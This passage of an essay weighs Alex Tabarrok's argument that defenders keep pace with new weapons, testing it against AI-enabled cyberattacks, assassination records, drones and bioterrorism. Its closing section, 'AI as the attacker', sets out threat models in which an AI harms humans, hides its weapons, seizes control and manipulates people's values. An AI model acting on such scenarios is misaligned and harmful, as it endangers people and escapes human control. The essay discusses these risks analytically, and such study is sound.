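If people have spent most of the history of computing at the low end of this curve, more searching alone could shift the balance a good deal, without any new kind of attack. The historical record Tabarrok cites does not show where on the curve AI will put them.

Defenders who find a flaw first still have to write and test a fix, and then everybody who uses the software has to install it. Fin Moorhouse's point about fixed delays applies here. If users take three weeks to install a fix, they are safe from attackers who need two months to exploit the flaw, but exposed for almost three weeks to attackers who need one day. People are also slow to respond to attacks in progress. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a company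 that hosts AI models.

### The forecast in 2026

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI and cyberattacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarizes their warning that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper and easier to carry out, and that organizations have only months to prepare. The signatories expected attacks that use AI to become more frequent and complicated. But according to Insurance Journal, they also thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and they called the time left to do this the "defenders' window". Because the letter is a forecast, it is not evidence that the offense-defense balance has already changed.

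For now, the developers of the strongest models can decide who uses them first. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings, and they are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. But Anthropic acknowledges in the joint statement that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, so the head start may be short.

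Tabarrok's narrow forecast has held so far, since no small group has taken down the internet. His broader claim that AI won't change the balance much is less certain. The weaknesses in encryption are already costing defenders money, even if no one ever exploits them, because companies have to replace systems that still work. Tabarrok could reply that total losses are still small compared with the internet's output, which may well be true.

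### Who can keep up

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more detailed argument for expecting defenders to recover. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that for years automated tools have been better at finding vulnerabilities than any unaided human. The tools were free to attackers too, but they mainly helped defenders, who paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

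Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the balance was "completely upset" for a brief period when malicious programs first spread across the internet by themselves, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience and prefer it to keeping powerful AI models from most people. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions can delay attackers by a few months at most.

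This precedent may not apply to AI, because the older tools found flaws but a skilled person still had to turn them into successful attacks. The companies behind the August letter expect AI to let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. A tool that removes the need for skill could help attackers more than one that only speeds up their search for flaws, even if defenders have it too.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers can use a new capability without the slow organizational changes that legitimate users need. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk", and that protecting them will take money and planning. The companies behind the August letter worried about similar places, including hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of these companies sell security products and could profit from alarm, but Kapoor and Narayanan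 name much the same likely victims while arguing for a calmer response.

The disagreement is largely about how long the bad period lasts and who suffers during it. In the illustration with 100 vulnerabilities, suppose attackers get good enough to find 90 of them. About one of those would still work against a software company that finds and fixes 99 percent of its flaws, while 81 would work against a hospital that has fixed only 10 percent. An average over both would hide this difference, and the software company's success would do little to help the hospital's patients. Cheap AI testing could find weaknesses in the hospital's network, but the hospital would still need staff to fix them and, in some cases, money to replace equipment that nobody can repair.

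## Rifles, drones and pathogens: whether defenders adjust

Whether that hospital can catch up depends partly on why defenders have usually kept up so far. Tabarrok has given two explanations. His 2023 essay relies on attackers having something of their own to protect. In the 2024 follow-up, the explanation depends on defenders finding protection they can afford.

In the 2023 essay, Tabarrok argues that hardly anyone is purely an attacker. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers need good security of their own. Attack and defense are what economists call complements, so each is worth more to someone who also has the other. Suppose a new weapon makes two rival countries twice as good at attacking and no better at defending. Neither gains on the other, and neither can safely send its whole army abroad, because its own territory is now easier to invade. Cullen O'Keefe adds that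 states have struggled to keep new weapons secret. A government that invents one should expect to face it eventually, so it has a strong reason to look for a defense.

This explains a stable balance of power better than it explains safety. Two countries with missiles that neither can stop are evenly matched, but either could destroy the other.

The 2024 follow-up drops the assumption that attackers have something to defend. Tabarrok compares fears about cheap attacks to the "peak oil" predictions of the early 2000s, when many books and documentaries forecast that dwindling oil would bring down civilization. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, but the collapse never came, because buyers found other sources and substitutes. If the price of oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer who can use $150 of vegetable oil instead will pay only $150. Tabarrok thinks people who extrapolate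 the power of a new weapon repeat the oil forecasters' mistake of assuming that everyone else's behavior will stay the same.

### A limit on the loss

His most extreme example is $10,000 of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. He argues that the navy won't simply lose its carriers, because it will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than they do. If V is the value at stake and D is the cost of the cheapest effective defense, then

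loss ≤ min(V, D).

With a $2 billion defense, the drones cost the navy $2 billion instead of $10 billion.

That caps the loss, but the cap can be very high. If the cheapest defense costs $9 billion, the navy should still buy it, and a $10,000 weapon will have made the navy $9 billion poorer. Even if the defense costs $2 billion, the navy spends $200,000 for each dollar spent on drones. A LessWrong reader objected that Tabarrok was assuming his conclusion that countermeasures stay cheap relative to the weapons. When they don't, people change their behavior and give up plans and supply chains that have become too expensive to defend. Tabarrok agreed that defenders can face extra costs, but said that forecasts very often greatly overestimate them. He is probably right about forecasts that assume no response, but that doesn't settle whether defenders will pay a tenth of the value at stake or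 nine tenths.

A reader of the 2023 essay gave the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as a real example of expensive defense. US forces won almost every battle, but the wars cost about $8 trillion over 20 years, more than three times the two countries' combined economic output in that time, and the United States eventually gave up. The example also supports Tabarrok's earlier point about invaders, since the Americans spent most of those years trying to hold territory they had taken quickly.

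The formula also treats the threat as fixed, although rivals respond to each other's spending. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021) modeled states that arm against one another in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, a large defensive advantage is best, because states can deter attacks cheaply. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. An intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because states spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that still break out are longer and more destructive.

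The oil comparison also makes defense look a little easier than it is. Vegetable oil was already on sale when the price of petroleum rose, and nobody was trying to stop it from working. A defense against a new weapon may not exist yet, in which case D is effectively infinite and the cap is the full value at stake. Once a defense exists, attackers will look for a way around it.

### Rifles and presidents

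Tabarrok's main historical example is the protection of US presidents. Guns in the nineteenth century were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close. Accurate rifles later let almost anyone shoot from half a kilometer away. Tabarrok says it would have been a mistake to predict a large increase in assassinations, because the Secret Service could put presidents behind glass and buy an armored limousine, "The Beast".

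The history of the presidency fits this account, but it contains very few cases. Assassins have killed four sitting presidents, three with handguns at close range (Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley) and one with a rifle (Kennedy). After McKinley's death in 1901, Congress told the Secret Service to protect presidents. His was the third killing in 112 years, and there has been one in the 125 years since. If each killing were equally likely to fall in either period, at least three of the four would fall in the first about 31 percent of the time, so the drop could easily be chance.

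NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?*, a summary of research by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, counts 298 serious attempts on national leaders worldwide since 1875, in which the attacker fired or set off the weapon. Of these, 59 succeeded. Killings have risen to record levels in recent decades, with an assassination in nearly two of every three years since 1950. This looks like evidence against Tabarrok's argument, but there are also far more countries now, so the risk to any one leader may not have risen.

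The breakdown by weapon, which the blogger nancylebov quotes from the same research, is a better test of protection. Attackers used guns in 55 percent of attempts and killed the leader in about 30 percent of those. They used explosives in 31 percent of attempts and killed the leader in 7 percent of those. Attempts and deaths have risen and fallen together over time. If bodyguards had become much better at saving leaders once an attack began, deaths should have fallen relative to attempts. But good protection also deters some attackers and catches others before they fire, and these cases don't appear in the data. The figures also combine rifles with pistols, so they can't show what effect accurate rifles had.

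Tabarrok's account predicts that spending on protection rose, but the follow-up gives no figures for it. The Secret Service's total budget would be too broad a measure because the agency also investigates financial crime. Budgets would also miss changes in how presidents behave. McKinley's killer reached him by waiting in line to meet him, and Kennedy was riding through Dallas in an open car when he was shot. Presidents later gave up open cars, a small example of the changed behavior the LessWrong reader had in mind.

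Recent attacks also show that a defense can fail even after it has been bought. At a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, a gunman fired eight shots and wounded former president Donald Trump, who was running for office again. DiMella (2026) reports in *Two years after Butler, threats against Trump keep assassination attempt in sharp focus* that an inspector general later found the Secret Service had missed several opportunities to prevent the shooting. An effective defense was available and affordable, but Trump survived largely by luck. The Service then overhauled its intelligence and communications, according to Carter (2026) in *New threats test post-Butler Secret Service reforms*.

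Another shooting took place in April 2026, at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner. The timeline in ABC News' *White House correspondents' dinner shooting* (2026) suggests weeks of planning. This time a Secret Service officer stopped the attack (Parks, *Secret Service officer who stopped WHCA dinner attack to receive award*, 2026). Defenders did learn from Butler, but one success can't show that the reforms caused the better outcome.

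Tabarrok expects the same pattern with assassin drones, which he thinks will be small, fast, cheap and possibly autonomous. Governments would respond with counter-drones, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, or more bulletproof glass. The poor record of explosives is mildly reassuring, although a bomb that can follow its target may work better than past bombs.

This forecast is plausible for presidents, because governments will pay almost anything to keep them alive, but attackers can choose other targets. If a drone defense costs $1 million a year per person, a country can protect 100 senior officials for $100 million a year, but covering 10,000 judges, mayors and legislators would cost $10 billion. It will probably leave many of them exposed. The loss is still capped for each of them, but for a mayor whose town can't afford the equipment, the cap is the value of the mayor's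 life.

### Pathogens and lone attackers

Tabarrok's evidence from biology is that attacks did not visibly increase as genome sequencing became a million times cheaper. The number of attacks is low. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone searched the historical record and found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. In Oregon in 1984, members of a religious movement contaminated salad bars, which caused 751 of the injuries. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the deaths. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, cites the search in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

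Leigh thinks "capability has been the binding constraint" on terrorists, who kept trying for decades with whatever they had, and he doesn't credit defenders with the low death toll. If he is right, the toll is low mostly because these weapons are hard to make, and we can infer little from it about whether defenders could adjust if the weapons became easier to make.

Sequencing is also an odd measure of the threat, because it reads genetic material rather than making it. Leigh lists rapid sequencing among the defenses, since it helps doctors identify a new disease. The falling price of sequencing may have helped defenders more than attackers.

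A LessWrong reader objected that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote, so terrorists with limited resources might barely have begun to notice. It has now been affordable for about eleven years, which is still a short time for events this rare. If cheap biotechnology had raised the risk to one major attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in eleven years would be e^−1.1, or about one in three.

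The complements explanation has a worse problem. Wei Dai, a contributor to both forums, pointed out that it doesn't cover the case that opens Tabarrok's essay, because a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't also a defender. David Manheim, another EA Forum commenter, thought the explanation reasonable for many past cases but "not at all reassuring" for bioweapons, where there is a clear asymmetry. He argued that, to the extent that it explains the past, it is a reason to worry more about the combination of AI and biology. This seems right, for the same reason that Fearon's cautious rulers are a weak precedent for attackers with little at stake.

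Less exotic technologies have already helped lone attackers. Ben Stewart mentioned terrorists' improvised explosives, which are cheap to make but expensive to defend against. Marcel D argued that rapid-fire guns let one person kill far more people in a given time, whatever has happened to the balance between states.

The remaining explanation, from the 2024 follow-up, is that defenders spend money to protect themselves. This could still work against an attacker with nothing to lose, since a vaccine protects people whatever the attacker's motives. But Chris Said, replying to the 2023 essay, doubted that people would like the result. If making viruses became easy, the world might need hundreds of vaccines for hundreds of new diseases, and there are biological limits on how well a single vaccine can cover many of them. People would have to resort to isolation or something like ultraviolet light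 in every building to sterilize the air. Said worried that such light might cause immune problems or leave people more vulnerable to any infection that got through. He accepted that these measures might keep the overall death rate low, in which case a graph of deaths would look stable even though daily life had become much worse.

Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, explain why defending against pathogens is harder than protecting software. Programmers can rewrite a flawed program, but nobody understands the human body well enough, or can change it easily enough, to remove most of its weaknesses. Smith and Naam therefore want defenses outside the body, such as early detection and cleaner indoor air, and efforts to stop people from making biological weapons. Biologists disagree about the danger. In one exchange that Smith and Naam link to, Sam Rodriques calls people "totally miscalibrated"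 about AI-designed viruses and expects the benefits to medicine to be far larger, while Kevin Esvelt of MIT asks colleagues not to assert confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilization.

A navy owns its carriers, so it has good reason to buy a defense that costs less than losing them. But protection against pandemics benefits everyone, including people in countries that contribute nothing, so each government is tempted to wait for others to pay for it. Leigh adds that voters barely notice successful prevention. Governments could therefore fail to buy an effective defense even if it cost far less than a pandemic.

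The evidence on whether AI has already made attacks easier is mixed. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Smith and Naam, the median expert expected AI models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, but models had already done so by April 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), however, reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

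Developers have become more cautious. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests used for such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

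### AI as the attacker

An AI system that attacked people for its own ends might have even less to defend than a terrorist, who has a body to protect. O'Keefe points out that people depend on biological processes that machines do not share. He gives the deliberately crude example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments, and most would probably die anyway, but the AI would be in little danger if it no longer needed human labor.

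In other cases it might prevent others from using its own weapons against it by keeping them secret, basing them on science that people can't follow, designing them so that people can't operate them, or taking control before anyone has time to copy them. Wei Dai raised a subtler version of the same asymmetry, in which AIs or groups whose values are permanently fixed could manipulate everyone else's values without having to guard their own.

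In the LessWrong discussion, one reader replied that until infrastructure is fully automated, a plague that kills people also threatens the AI that depends on them. Others found this only partly reassuring, because a very capable AI might build its own infrastructure faster than people expect, and it might not mind being destroyed, since plenty of humans have carried out suicidal attacks.

Another reader doubted that wars between people could teach us much about conflict with an AI, because the winner nearly always wants somewhere livable afterwards. The reader suggested that how humans have treated buffalo or rats might be a better guide. O'Keefe partly agreed but still thought it useful to ask about offense and defense. People already hold most of what an AI might want to seize, so they are the defenders. They can ask, for example, how well they could protect the command of nuclear weapons.

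Even if an effective defense exists, people need time to find and build it. The reader who compared the problem to foxes and rabbits also gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes while a second learns to detect them. Training works while the two improve at a similar pace, but if either gets too far ahead, the other does not recover. The reader feared that AI could shift the balance so quickly that people would not recover either.

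Human rivals have usually recovered, but sometimes slowly. A commenter on the 2023 essay agreed that there is a long-run equilibrium, but thought the important questions were how long it takes to arrive and how much damage people suffer in the meantime. The commenter estimated that better logistics kept the Mongols ahead of their enemies for 60 years. Americans were also slow to adjust. Congress assigned the Secret Service to protect presidents only after three had been assassinated, and the country survived to learn from those losses because each president had a successor.
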